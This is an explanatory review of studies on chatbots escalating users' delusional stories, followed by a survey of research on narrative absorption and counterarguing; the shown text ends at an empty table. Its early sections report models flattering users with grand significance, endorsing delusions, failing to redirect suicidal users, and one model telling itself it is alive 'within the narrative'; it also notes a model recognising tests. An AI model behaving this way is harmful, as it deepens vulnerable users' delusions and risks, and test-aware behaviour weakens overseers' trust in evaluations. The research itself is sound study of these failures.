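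Of the 16 behaviours, the closest to escalation is ascribing grand significance to the user or the conversation. Dismissing counterevidence is also relevant, because it protects a story from correction. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behaviour in the windows chosen for that behaviour.

| Model | Grand significance | Dismissing counterevidence | Endorsing a delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
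| Original chatbots | 81.8 | 22.4 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.6 | 0.8 | 18.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.1 | 5.7 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6 | 3.6 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.5 | 1.5 | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.6 | 0.6 | 15.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.3 | 1.0 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5 | 13.2 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.3 | 4.4 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10.5 | 0.2 | 9.0 |
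| Qwen3.5 397B | 24.5 | 1.3 | 19.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 49.1 | 6.9 | 62.3 |

Every tested model did better than the original chatbots, but the size of the improvement is misleading. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet its own rate of grand significance fell from about 82% to 45% on replay. The researchers chose these windows because the behaviour was frequent there, so new replies would usually show less of it, even from the same model. The replay also lacked ChatGPT's hidden instructions and its memory of other conversations, so Moore and colleagues warn that it may understate the rates in real use.

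Newer models were not always better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, though GPT-5.4 then did much better. Larger models were not reliably better either. The larger Qwen model attributed grand significance more than twice as often as the smaller one, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so more often than the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Giving a model more time to reason made little difference. With high reasoning, GPT-5.4's rate for the group of behaviours that includes endorsing delusions fell by 2.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The larger Qwen model's written reasoning suggests a possible explanation, as it often justified a reply by treating the conversation as creative writing or role-play. In one case it wrote that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" it was alive. This is consistent with the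 model staying inside the story, although written reasoning does not always reflect what determines a model's answers.

GPT-5.4's results show that a model can avoid continuing a story already under way. After up to 19 messages of a real user's grand story, GPT-5.4 ascribed grand significance in about one reply in fifteen. It still offered positive affirmation in 61.7% of replies in the windows chosen for that behaviour. It seems to have dropped most of the grand claims but kept much of the warmth, as GPT-5 did in the Princeton audit.

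A longer conversation history weakened this resistance in some respects. Moore and colleagues added earlier messages from the same conversations to GPT-5.4's input and adjusted for how often the previous replies had already shown the behaviour. Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviours by about 4 points and of relationship behaviours, such as expressing romantic interest, by about 6. With 350 extra messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of its replies to users who expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. The added messages had no clear effect on sycophantic behaviours, the group that includes grand significance.

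### What replay leaves out

A replay measures how a model responds to a story that another chatbot helped to write, so the score may not reflect how often the model would start escalating on its own. For example, consider two hypothetical models that both raise the stakes in 60% of replies once a story is escalating. Before then, the first raises them in 10% of replies and the second in 1%. They would score the same on replayed spirals, but in a live conversation of 20 replies, the first would have an 88% chance of starting to escalate and the second an 18% chance.

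Because each reply is discarded, a tested model's earlier messages also can't influence its later ones. If the model challenges the user, the next sample contains the original chatbot's flattering reply instead, and the user's next message responds to that. The tested model's answers therefore can't calm the conversation or make it worse. The history may also contain replies that the tested model would never have written, so it may be tested in situations that its own users might not reach.

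Putting a model in a conversation it didn't write is still useful for testing whether it can recover. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes a test that replays conversations in which older Claude models had sometimes responded badly. A newer model receives the old replies as if they were its own, which the company compares to steering a ship that is already moving. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73%, against 36% for Opus 4.1. These scores measure how well a model recovers once a conversation has gone wrong, so a model with a high score might still have let the conversation go wrong itself.

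### The same distress, with and without a delusion

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, June 2026) used live conversations with 30 fictional users, based on 40 reported cases. Each user had two matched versions. Both began with the same untroubled messages, and the user's distress grew over 16 turns until it included thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. In one version, the user also held a delusion: that the AI was sentient, that they had a genuine relationship with it, or that they had a spiritual mission.

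The table shows how often six models directed the user towards professional or other support in the last and most dangerous phase.

| Model | Distress only | Distress within a delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 49% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 42% | 12% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29% | 6% |

These figures average over three schedules for how quickly the distress grew. On the most even schedule, OLMo's rate fell from 37.2% to 8.3%, the 4.5-fold reduction that the study reports as its main result. The two commercial models hardly changed, and Llama 3.3 70B intervened slightly more often when a delusion was present.

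The failing models could still recognise distress but did not act on it. When the researchers asked them to assess the user before replying, they rated distress as moderate, the highest level available, in at least 88% of the delusional turns in this phase. Qwen told a fictional student who believed it was sentient that the student's isolation was "intention", an injury was a "boundary" and a plan to leave for somewhere remote was "merging". These answers are narrative escalation because each gave the danger a larger meaning in the story, but the study's scores record only that the model confirmed a delusion, enabled harm and offered no help.

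Aquilina and colleagues propose that a model builds up "narrative debt" each time it accepts a delusional premise, making it harder for the model to intervene later. To test this, they counted how many turns in a row a model had accepted the user's premises and, separately, how many in a row it had validated the user's feelings. In delusional conversations, longer runs of accepted premises went with fewer interventions (a correlation of −0.44). In distress-only conversations, longer runs went with slightly more interventions (+0.26). After at least four such turns, models intervened 24% of the time in delusional conversations and 60% of the time in distress-only ones.

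Validation was also associated with fewer interventions, about equally in both kinds of conversation (roughly −0.33). Although it was therefore not harmless, it cannot explain why delusions made the models so much worse.

Narrative debt fits the idea that a model stays inside a story because its own replies have committed it to one. But the reported correlations combine all six models. Claude and GPT-5.5 rarely confirm delusions and nearly always intervene, while OLMo and Qwen often confirm them and rarely intervene. These differences between models could produce a strong correlation even if no debt built up within any conversation. Replacing the model's replies in a saved conversation with sober ones, the test suggested earlier for self-influence, would give better evidence.

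### Whether a prompt can fix it

The researchers also tried adding instructions to the four open models, since the commercial ones had little room to improve. In the distress-only conversations, asking a model to assess the user's distress before replying multiplied the odds of a worse rating for enabling harm by 0.36. When a delusion was present, a further factor of 2.69 cancelled out this improvement (0.36 × 2.69 ≈ 0.97). The study's abstract describes this as backfiring, but on these numbers the instruction had almost no effect in those conversations.

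Only one instruction significantly reduced the confirmation of delusions. It asked the model to assess whether the user was delusional and then write itself a recommendation for how to reply. Its effect on interventions was less clear. A delusion multiplied the odds of an intervention by 0.43 without added instructions and by about 0.71 with this one. This improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.098), but it became significant when a different model judged the replies.

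This remedy also depends on the model noticing the delusion. OLMo missed 80% of delusional turns, while Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 62% of the turns in distress-only conversations. Asking the model to summarise the conversation before each reply lowered the odds of an intervention by 39%, perhaps because the model was repeating the delusion to itself. Since the simulated user responded to each reply, the conversations diverged, so the comparisons measure an instruction's effect on a whole conversation, not on any single reply.

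### Stakes, agreement and delusional content

Of these tests, only Spiral-Bench and the Princeton audit score escalation directly, and the audit's figures cover only GPT-4o and GPT-5. DelusionEval measures the grand significance of a claim, but not whether the claim has grown. The matched study measures delusional content and safety. Its counts of how often a model accepts a premise come close to measuring whether the model stays in a story, but not whether it escalates the story.

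Other turn-by-turn studies of conversations also measure something other than narrative escalation. *AI Psychosis* (2026), which uses simulated Reddit users, scores delusion-related language. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) adapts Spiral-Bench so that models state their assumptions about the user alongside each reply. All tested models increasingly assumed that the user wanted emotional support, companionship and a sense of belonging. This change in how a model treats the user could happen without any plot.

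Developers' own reports on newer models also lack an escalation score, so how strongly the models of late 2026 escalate remains largely unknown. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1 describes tests of how the model replies to users with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and tests for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, Anthropic reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" replies that discourage or moralise too much. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports safer replies than GPT-5.6 Sol gave in severe cases where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request. Such cases could include delusional spirals, but also many other things.

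Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, although this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. It may be fairly easy for a model to recognise a test when the simulated seeker writes everything in lower case and always stays curious.

A direct test of premise 1 would use matched live conversations. In one version, the simulated user would bring the chatbot a pattern they had found in some numbers. In the other, they would ask about the same pattern in a stranger's work. After every reply, graders would record the largest claim made so far and any new evidence. If the claims grew faster in the first version, with the evidence held equal, the user's place in the story would be causing the escalation.

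## Absorption in a story and the search for false notes

Tests on chatbots cover only half of the proposed explanation. The other half concerns people and starts from premise 4, that people absorbed in a story think of fewer objections to it. The best-known evidence for this premise is four experiments that Green and Brock published in 2000, in which students read short stories on paper.

### The traveller and the scale

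In a 1993 book, the psychologist Richard Gerrig compared a reader to a traveller who goes some distance from home, loses touch with parts of it while away, and comes back somewhat changed. Green and Brock based their account of narrative transportation, or absorption in a story, on this comparison. An absorbed reader may not notice somebody walking into the room and may also lose sight of facts that contradict the story. The second effect matters more for premise 4.

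To measure this state, the researchers had readers rate 15 statements from 1 to 7 after finishing a story. One is "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". Another, "I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative", is scored in reverse. Four are about how vividly the reader pictured particular characters or things. Possible totals range from 15 to 105. When they replaced the murder in one story with a clown blowing bubbles, the average total fell from 73.94 to 62.31, so the scale responds to what happens in a story.

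None of the statements mentions doubt, so a link between absorption and lack of doubt would not be circular. But one of them, "The events in the narrative have changed my life", comes close to measuring the story's influence.

The scale also gives a single score for the whole story, based on people's memory of the experience. Green and Appel describe a later method in which people report their state continuously. People who were more absorbed also thought more about themselves and the real world, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that absorbed people leave the real world behind.

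### Following a story and weighing an argument

When Green and Brock wrote, the leading theories of persuasion dealt with arguments. In these theories, people who are motivated to think about a message engage in cognitive elaboration, which means they compare its claims with what they already know and judge the quality of its arguments. People without that motivation rely on shortcuts, such as whether the speaker seems trustworthy.

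Green and Brock argue that absorption is neither of these. Elaboration connects a message to a person's own opinions and experience, while absorption concentrates their thoughts on the story. An absorbed reader may be thinking hard about what will happen to the girl rather than whether the account is true. In a sample of 274 students, absorption had almost no correlation (0.09) with how much they enjoyed effortful thinking, so the absorbed readers were not simply people who dislike it.

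Absorption could change beliefs in three ways. Readers may raise fewer objections. The events may feel like personal experience, which strongly shapes attitudes. Readers may also grow attached to the characters and give more weight to what those characters believe or suffer.

Only the lack of objections is relevant to premise 4. A reader who is moved by a character's death could come to agree with a story while objecting to as much of it as anyone else. Studies therefore need to count readers' objections, not just show that absorbed readers hold beliefs closer to the story's.

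### Whether disbelief takes effort

Green and Brock build on the theory of belief by default, which the psychologist Daniel Gilbert took from Spinoza. Descartes had thought instead that people can understand a statement first and decide later whether to believe it. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) compare ideas in the mind to books in a library that tags only the false ones. If the librarian is interrupted before tagging a false book, that book looks just like a true one.

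In one set of experiments, people learned invented facts, including some about an imaginary animal called a glark, and saw on a screen whether each was true or false. Sometimes they also had to press a key when a tone sounded. They later tended to mistake false statements for true ones if a tone had sounded while they were learning them, but not the reverse.

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone reported a more consequential version in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993). Participants read crime reports in which the colour of the text marked some statements as false, then recommended prison sentences. *Read the Sequences*, an online essay collection, reports that distracted readers recommended an average of 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime and nearly twice as long when they made it look worse, while undistracted readers averaged 6.03 and 7.03 years. *Belief*,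 a philosophical defence of Gilbert's view, treats such results as more than lapses of memory because the readers used the false statements in their reasoning.

But Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008) point out in *You don't have to believe everything you read* that Gilbert's participants had no knowledge against which to check statements about glarks. In their own experiments, people who had relevant knowledge rejected false statements efficiently, even while doing a second task. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated one of Gilbert's experiments with statements about the real world. Participants mistook false statements for true more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, but less often when they were implausible.

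Disbelief therefore seems to take the most effort when a claim is plausible and the reader knows little about the subject, as Allan Brooks knew little about encryption. Readers may need hardly any effort to reject an absurd claim about a familiar subject, unless absorption stops them from using what they know. Gilbert's experiments did not test whether absorption has this effect, because they interrupted people with tones and numbers rather than a gripping plot.

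### Four experiments with students

The first three of Green and Brock's experiments used "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page story adapted from a true account in a bestselling book about how people die. A college student takes her little sister, Katie, to a mall, where a psychiatric patient stabs Katie to death. The story implies, without arguing, that such attacks are likely, that psychiatric patients need supervision and that the world is unjust. After reading it, students answered questions about these beliefs.

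| Experiment | Students | What the researchers varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | Fact or fiction label | More absorbed readers thought violence more common; other beliefs did not differ reliably |
| 2 | 69 | Fact or fiction label; three reading instructions | More absorbed readers marked fewer false notes; one belief differed reliably |
| 3 | 274 | Fact, fiction or dream label; two reading instructions | More absorbed readers were closer to the story on three of four belief measures |
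| 4 | 258 | Fact or fiction label; two reading instructions; relevant story or none | An instruction that lowered absorption also lowered agreement |

In the first three experiments, the researchers split readers in half by absorption score and compared the two groups. The differences were small. In Experiment 3, the more absorbed half scored 11.56 on perceived violence and the less absorbed half 10.78, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation.

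People who already saw the world as violent might have found the story more absorbing. To check this, the researchers measured the beliefs of another 50 students five to nine weeks before they read the story. Those beliefs did not predict absorption, which makes this explanation less likely, though 50 students is a small sample for ruling it out.

All the participants were undergraduates, and the four experiments used only two main stories. *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects* reports that the same narrative produced different patterns of absorption and counterarguing in three samples, so results from these students may not hold for other readers.

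### Counting the false notes

Psychologists usually measure counterarguing by having people list their thoughts about a message and counting those that dispute it. This did not work for the story "Murder at the Mall". Students wrote "Horrifying", for example, or that the sister would carry emotional scars for life, and the researchers could not classify such thoughts as for or against anything.

Green and Brock devised a different measure for Experiment 2. After the other questionnaires, students went back over the story and circled its "Pinocchios", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or did not make sense. They had practised on a sample paragraph and could circle as much or as little as they liked.

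The more absorbed half of the students circled 4.13 false notes on average, and the less absorbed half circled 10.52. The ratio was almost the same for the number of lines marked, 6.71 to 17.22. Both differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, though not by a wide margin. Individual students circled between 0 and 48 passages. With roughly 30 students in each half, one who circled 48 passages would add about 1.5 to that half's average, and the published averages do not show whether a few students who circled many passages produced much of the gap.

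This is what premise 4 predicts, but the order of the tasks allows other explanations. Students marked the false notes after they had finished the story and answered questions about it. The circles therefore show how much they rejected when told to look, not how much they doubted while reading. An absorbed reader might have had doubts while reading and forgotten them, or might have been reluctant to criticise a story that had just moved her.

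Noticing false notes could instead have reduced absorption, because a reader who notices an implausible detail early on may never get into the story. The two halves may also have differed in other ways. Women reported much more absorption than men in this experiment (75.87 against 66.22), so the more absorbed half probably contained more women.

Readers who marked few false notes did not necessarily miss real errors. The story came from a true account, and the researchers do not describe planting any mistakes in it. The less absorbed students may have been more alert, or they may have marked sound passages as false.

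The experiment included an attempt to change absorption directly. Some students were told to immerse themselves as an actor would ("You are now Joan Mason!"), some simply to pay attention, and some to look for words too hard for a fourth-grader (about nine or ten years old). Their average absorption scores were 73.85, 70.72 and 65.00, a difference that fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Several of the students looking for hard words admitted that they got caught up in the story and could not keep to the task.

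The instructions had no significant effect on beliefs or on the number of false notes. With only 20 to 26 students per group, the study could have missed a real effect, so this result does not refute premise 4. But it means the figures of 4.13 and 10.52 show only a correlation between two things that readers reported about the same story. The study also had too few readers to test whether finding fewer false notes explained any change in belief.

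### Lowering absorption on purpose

Experiment 4 used a less gripping story, "Two Were Left", about a boy and his dog stranded on an ice floe. Both are starving, but neither can bring himself to kill the other, and a pilot rescues them. This time, students had to confirm on paper that they understood their instructions before they began. Some read normally and others looked for difficult words. Control groups read an unrelated story or no story. Green and Brock report 258 participants, but their group sizes add up to about 300, with about 165 readers of the main story and 135 controls.

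The belief score in the table runs from 1 to 7 and measures agreement with what the story implies about loyalty and friendship.

| Group | Absorption | Belief score |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | not applicable | 4.50 |
| Hunting for difficult words | 58.97 | 4.65 |
| Reading normally | 63.81 | 4.86 |

People who read normally scored 0.36 points above the controls, while those who hunted for words scored only 0.15 above. Because the experimenters decided who would hunt for words, readers' taste for such stories cannot easily explain the gap. This is much better evidence that absorption itself affects beliefs than the first three experiments provide.

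Hunting for words may also have had other effects. Readers who did this missed slightly more questions about the plot, an average of 0.51 compared with 0.11. The difference in beliefs was no longer significant when the analysis adjusted for this (p = 0.10), but it remained significant when the analysis instead used another measure of how well readers had followed the story (p = 0.04).

The main gap in the evidence for premise 4 is that nobody counted false notes in Experiment 4. The experiment shows that less absorbed readers agreed less with the story, but it doesn't show that they objected to it more. The result is also hard to reconcile with Gilbert's theory. If disbelief takes effort, readers busy with a second task should disbelieve less and so agree with the story more, but they agreed less.

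The other two routes explain this more easily. A story scanned for hard words can hardly feel like lived experience, and the readers who scanned for them liked both the boy and the dog less than normal readers did. Looking for faults in the wording may also have made them more critical, in which case objections would be part of the explanation after all.

Later work has mostly confirmed that absorption is easier to lower than to raise. In one experiment that Green and Appel review, readers who had to count numbers on the screen while reading were less absorbed than those who started counting afterwards. Telling people to immerse themselves has had little effect, although practice in vivid imagining raised absorption in one study and favourable reviews have raised it in several. These experiments therefore provide more evidence about the effects of reduced absorption than about those of unusually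 deep absorption.

### Fact, fiction and fake

Green and Brock also varied what students believed they were reading. They presented the same text to some students as a newspaper report and to others as a magazine short story. Experiment 3 added a third label, a doctor's dream, and Experiment 4 used the labels historical account and fiction. Across all readers, the label made no reliable difference to absorption, beliefs or liking for the characters.

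One possible reason is that students did not take in the labels. In each of the first three experiments, about a third of them could not correctly say afterwards whether the story was true, even though the label was in bold type and, in two of them, appeared on every page. The most common mistake was to remember fiction as fact.

Among students in Experiment 2 who identified the label correctly, those who read the "fact" version agreed more with the story on two measures, restricting psychiatric patients (95.71 against 84.5) and whether crime doesn't pay (51.21 against 38.74). But in the same kind of analysis in Experiment 1, readers of the "fiction" version thought violence was more common. Selecting students by what they remember also undermines the comparison, because those who remember a label may differ from those who forget it.

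Experiment 4 dealt with the problem by making students confirm the label before they read. Of the 165 students, 154 got the label right, and the fact and fiction labels still had the same effect on beliefs. However, the result for psychiatric patients had nearly recurred in Experiment 3, so a "fact" label may sometimes make a story slightly more persuasive.

Giving the same text different labels may not really test fiction against fact. A literary scholar raises this doubt in the University of Cambridge's *The Problem of Evidence (2)*, and "Murder at the Mall" had the realism of a true account under either label. A novelist can also invent a murder and still describe hospitals accurately, so a reader who learns about psychiatric care from a novel is not necessarily making a mistake.

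In *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, Appel and Malečkar told some readers that a story was fake, meaning that its author had made it up and passed it off as true. They told others it was non-fiction or fiction. Among 186 participants, the story was more persuasive than an unrelated one under all three labels. But readers were less absorbed under the "fake" label than under the "fiction" label, which seems to have made the story less persuasive. The gap between "non-fiction" and "fake" was wider among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

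Learning the truth afterwards does not undo the effect either. In a study that Green and Appel describe, readers who found out that an author had deceived them thought less of the author, but their attitudes remained closer to the story's than those of people who had not read it. In another, readers who were warned that stories might contain errors still repeated them in a quiz, for example by naming St Petersburg as the capital of Russia. Absorption may not cause that kind of mistake. Another set of studies found that it was unrelated to how many false facts people picked up, and that people picked up more from lists than from stories.

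A general notice that a text may contain mistakes is weaker than a "fake" label because readers still have to work out which statements, if any, are false. They may also forget the notice. Notices about where a text came from have not done much better. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) supports this, but its evidence comes from messages about public policy, not stories.

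Reminding readers that something is only a story could even make them less careful. In *Fact versus fiction labeling*, students read a speech labelled either as a real event or as a dramatic creation. The "fact" label appeared to make them more critical, but the speech was equally persuasive under both labels.

Ford and Nadarevic (2025) found that people remember true-or-false feedback better when it clashes with how plausible a statement seems. This suggests that readers are more likely to remember that a believable claim was false if the correction is attached to that claim, but they may still be persuaded by the rest of the story.

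## How much stories lower resistance, and when they do not

Green and Brock's count of false notes came from 69 students and one story. To estimate how much stories weaken objections in general, researchers use meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies. *Overcoming resistance through narratives* (Ratcliff and Sun, 2020) is a meta-analysis of resistance. Resistance includes counterarguing but also, as Green and Appel explain, anger, belittling the message and feeling that somebody is trying to limit one's freedom.

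### The size of the effect

Ratcliff and Sun first examined experiments that compared stories with non-narrative messages. Across 15 results from nine experiments, people resisted the stories less (d = −0.213). Here d is the difference between the two groups' average resistance in standard deviations, so the groups differed by about a fifth of the usual spread between people. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the story group would be less resistant than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The type of message explains about 1% of the variation in resistance.

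They then pooled 63 results from 25 studies and found that people who were more engaged in a story resisted it less on average, with a correlation of −0.131. Squaring this shows that engagement and resistance have 1.7% of their variation in common. If researchers split an audience in half by engagement and again by resistance, about 54% of the more engaged half would also be in the less resistant half.

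If the experimenters randomly assigned who received a story, the comparison of messages supports the claim that stories as a whole lower resistance. A story might do this because it absorbs people, or because it contains fewer explicit claims to object to. The correlation is closer to premise 4, but it cannot show whether engagement lowers resistance. The two figures support different parts of the premise, and neither establishes that absorption makes people object less.

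A single study would need about 450 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as weak as −0.131. With 69 people, only a correlation of about 0.24 or stronger would reach statistical significance, so Green and Brock's result probably overstates the typical relationship.

Absorption is much more closely related to agreement than to lower resistance. *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects*, by Yiwei Xu, Liana Winett and Jeff Niederdeppe, cites average correlations of absorption with agreement of 0.32 to 0.33, but with resistance of only −0.15. In their own three samples, the correlation between counterarguing and agreement averaged about −0.75. Even if absorption lowered resistance and lower resistance produced agreement, this would explain a correlation of only about 0.11 (0.15 × 0.75), roughly a third of the total. The rest would have to come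 from something else, such as emotion or attachment to the characters.

### Persuasion at once and two months later

Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, pooled 14 experiments that measured persuasion both immediately and after a delay. Each participant received one story or one non-narrative message, nearly always about health. The delays ranged from 1 to 180 days and averaged 62. The table gives the stories' advantage as d.

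| Outcome | Immediately | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Attitudes | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Intentions | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Behaviour | not available | 0.15 |
| Beliefs | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |

The stories kept their advantage, but people did not necessarily stay persuaded, because the effects of both kinds of message could have faded by the same amount.

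Stories absorbed people more than non-narrative messages did, but absorption accounted for only about 0.01 of the immediate advantage of 0.14, and its contribution to the delayed advantage was not significant. Only seven of the experiments measured absorption or something similar, and Oschatz and Marker warn that their analysis had little power to detect small effects.

The result for beliefs matters most for the proposed explanation, which concerns what users take to be true. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from experiments with films, television and radio. Stories moved beliefs by 0.316 standard deviations compared with no message or an unrelated one. Their advantage over non-narrative messages containing the same information was only 0.008, although the margin of error ran from −0.322 to 0.339. Stories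 can therefore change beliefs, but a plain statement of the same content may change them just as much.

Across all outcomes, stories had an advantage of 0.231 over equivalent non-narrative messages, but the difference was not statistically significant. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main strength of stories may be that people choose to watch them. Experiments usually miss this because they assign people a message to watch.

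Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, examined 30 systematic reviews and found that stories were more persuasive overall. The evidence was mixed when stories were compared with statistics, and clearer when they were compared with other alternatives. Reviews of the same field often include the same experiments, so 30 reviews are less evidence than they sound.

Statistics may even change beliefs more than stories do. *Affective resistance to narrative persuasion* (Appel, 2022) cites a 2015 meta-analysis of health messages in which statistical evidence had the larger effect on beliefs (a correlation of 0.16 in favour of statistics). One possible reason is that stories distract people from good arguments as well as bad ones. *Strategic Storytelling* (Krause and Rucker) reports three experiments on combining stories with facts. According to Green and Appel's summary, stories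 reduce people's attention to arguments, which helps when the arguments are weak and can hurt when they are strong.

### One story, three audiences

*Persuasive Message Design Choices* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) examines how consistent the effects of message design choices are. In a reanalysis of health studies cited by Xu and colleagues, O'Keefe and Hoeken found that stories had a small average advantage over non-narrative messages, a correlation of 0.06. They estimated that 95% of future results would fall between −0.11 and 0.24. If those results follow a bell curve, roughly one new comparison in four would favour the non-narrative message.

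Xu and colleagues looked for this kind of variation across three groups of Americans. In all three groups, each participant received one of two messages at random, both arguing for public investment in childcare. One told the story of Alisha and Jason, working parents in Denver who struggle to find affordable care, and the other made the case without characters or a plot. Participants then rated their absorption and counterarguing on scales from 1 to 7. The table lists the score for the story first.

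| Sample | People | Absorption | Counterarguing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 1,747 | 5.07 vs 5.21 | 3.05 vs 2.83 |
| State legislators | 297 | 4.81 vs 4.82 | 3.45 vs 2.93 |
| Online volunteers | 500 | 5.30 vs 4.95 | 2.63 vs 2.73 |

The story absorbed US adults slightly less than the plain argument did and led them to counterargue more. Legislators also counterargued the story more, but their absorption did not differ between the two. Only the online volunteers were more absorbed by the story, and even they did not counterargue significantly less. Before testing this third sample, Xu and colleagues predicted that the story would again increase counterarguing, but it did not.

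More counterarguing did not always mean less persuasion. Among US adults who had opposed the childcare policies, the story increased support more than the plain argument did. But it made legislators less inclined to promote the policies, apparently because of Republicans who already opposed them.

Xu and colleagues think differences between the audiences are the most likely explanation, though they cannot say which differences matter. Legislators may know more about the policies, have firmer party loyalties or notice attempts to persuade them more quickly. Timing might also have contributed, since the online volunteers took part in May 2020, after the pandemic had closed many childcare centres. The researchers warn against general claims about how stories work, and note that the sample whose results came closest to the theory's predictions was the one most like the samples in earlier research,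 which often relies on students and online volunteers.

The study is a weaker test of deep absorption because its story was only 671 words long and included arguments for the policies. The adapted absorption scale may also largely measure interest, since the plain argument, which had no characters, scored 5.21 out of 7 among US adults. Among legislators, the counterarguing scale had a correlation of −0.88 with support for the policies, so it may have measured little more than whether they disagreed.

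### Whether sceptics are harder to absorb

Early doubts could also explain the link between absorption and weaker resistance, by keeping people from becoming absorbed in the story, as may have happened in Green and Brock's experiment. Most published studies cannot rule this out because, as Xu and colleagues note, they measure absorption and counterarguing at the same time, after the message has ended.

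Some findings fit this explanation. Green and Appel describe a study in which people who believed in good luck were more absorbed in an advertisement about a lottery win, at least when they were not distracted. In an experiment by Appel, half the participants were first warned that the story advertisements were meant to manipulate them. The warning made their responses to the advertisements less favourable, partly by lowering absorption, but did not affect counterarguing.

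The warned viewers also resisted by finding the advertisements corny and inauthentic. Counts of counterarguments miss this reaction, because a viewer can find an advertisement corny and remain unpersuaded without having an argument to list. In another of Appel's experiments, with 259 people, advertisements that told a story provoked more of this reaction than those that did not. One of the stories was about a toddler who would not say the German word for "car" but said "Audi" when he saw one.

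People can become absorbed in a story even when they suspect it is trying to persuade them. Moyer-Gusé and Nabi, in *Explaining the Effects of Narrative in an Entertainment Television Program*, studied 367 undergraduates who watched either a drama or a non-narrative programme. According to Appel, those who saw more persuasive intent in the drama tended to be more absorbed in it. This may be because attentive viewers noticed more of everything, including the message.

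To test whether absorption lowers scepticism, researchers would need to randomly assign people to be more or less absorbed in the same story, then count their objections. If premise 4 is right, the less absorbed group should object more. To test whether scepticism lowers absorption, they would make randomly chosen people sceptical and measure how absorbed they became. Both effects could be real and reinforce each other, since a doubt might weaken absorption and make the next doubt more likely.

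Absorption is hard to change without changing something else. In *The Experience of Emotional Shifts in Narrative Persuasion*, researchers tried to change it alone by showing people a positive or negative review before the story. But a negative review can also give readers objections they would not have thought of. Green and Appel report that shuffling a story's parts lowers absorption, but it also gives readers real faults to find.

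A distracting task leaves readers less attention for finding faults, so if distracted readers still raised more objections, that would be strong evidence that absorption holds objections back. Planting a known number of errors in the story would also show whether absorbed readers miss real mistakes or merely criticise less.

### What repeated exposure might add

The evidence supports a weaker version of premise 4, in which people absorbed in a story tend to object slightly less, perhaps partly because they had fewer doubts to begin with. Some theories of narrative persuasion hold that strong involvement in a story minimises counterarguing. "Minimises" and "suppresses" are both too strong for a correlation that leaves about 98% of the variation unexplained, especially when the same story can increase counterarguing in some audiences.

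A small average effect could still hide a large effect on a minority of people. If a story lowered resistance by one standard deviation in one person in five and did nothing to the others, the average effect would be 0.2, almost exactly what Ratcliff and Sun found. A slight effect on everyone could produce the same average, so their average doesn't show which occurred.

Small effects might also add up over many instalments, as in a television serial or a chatbot conversation that lasts for weeks. If each instalment lowers resistance by 0.2 standard deviations and nothing fades, ten instalments lower it by 2 standard deviations. If the first lowers it by 0.2 and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 0.4. Experiments with a single message cannot show which pattern is closer to the truth.

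Research on long-term television viewing offers some indirect evidence. Green and Appel describe early studies in which heavy viewers tended to overestimate how common violence was. In later work by Appel, people who watched more crime fiction believed more strongly that the world is just, perhaps because fictional criminals usually get what they deserve. These findings are correlations, so people may instead be choosing programmes that suit what they already believe.

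Repetition also gives people more opportunities to doubt. If a viewer has a 5% chance of noticing a serious false note in each instalment, the chance of noticing at least one in 20 instalments is 64%. A competing story may also undo some of the persuasion. In *What if two involving stories contradict each other?* (2019), 840 people read texts on one side of several social issues, then texts on the other side two weeks later. Green and Appel report that people who were more easily absorbed were also more likely to change their minds again after the second set.

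People who stop believing in a serial can stop watching it, so a lack of objections at episode 50 might only mean that the sceptics left at episode three. To measure the effect of repetition itself, researchers would have to randomly assign the number of episodes each person is offered, and also count the objections of those who stop watching.

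## Whether absorption explains a chatbot user's lost doubt

Absorption seems to make readers and viewers slightly less critical, but a person typing to a chatbot may not be absorbed in the way a reader is. Premise 5 depends on the two states being alike. The table compares them on five features that matter to theories of absorption.

| Feature | Reader of a story | User in an escalating chat | Predicted absorption |
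|---|---|---|---|
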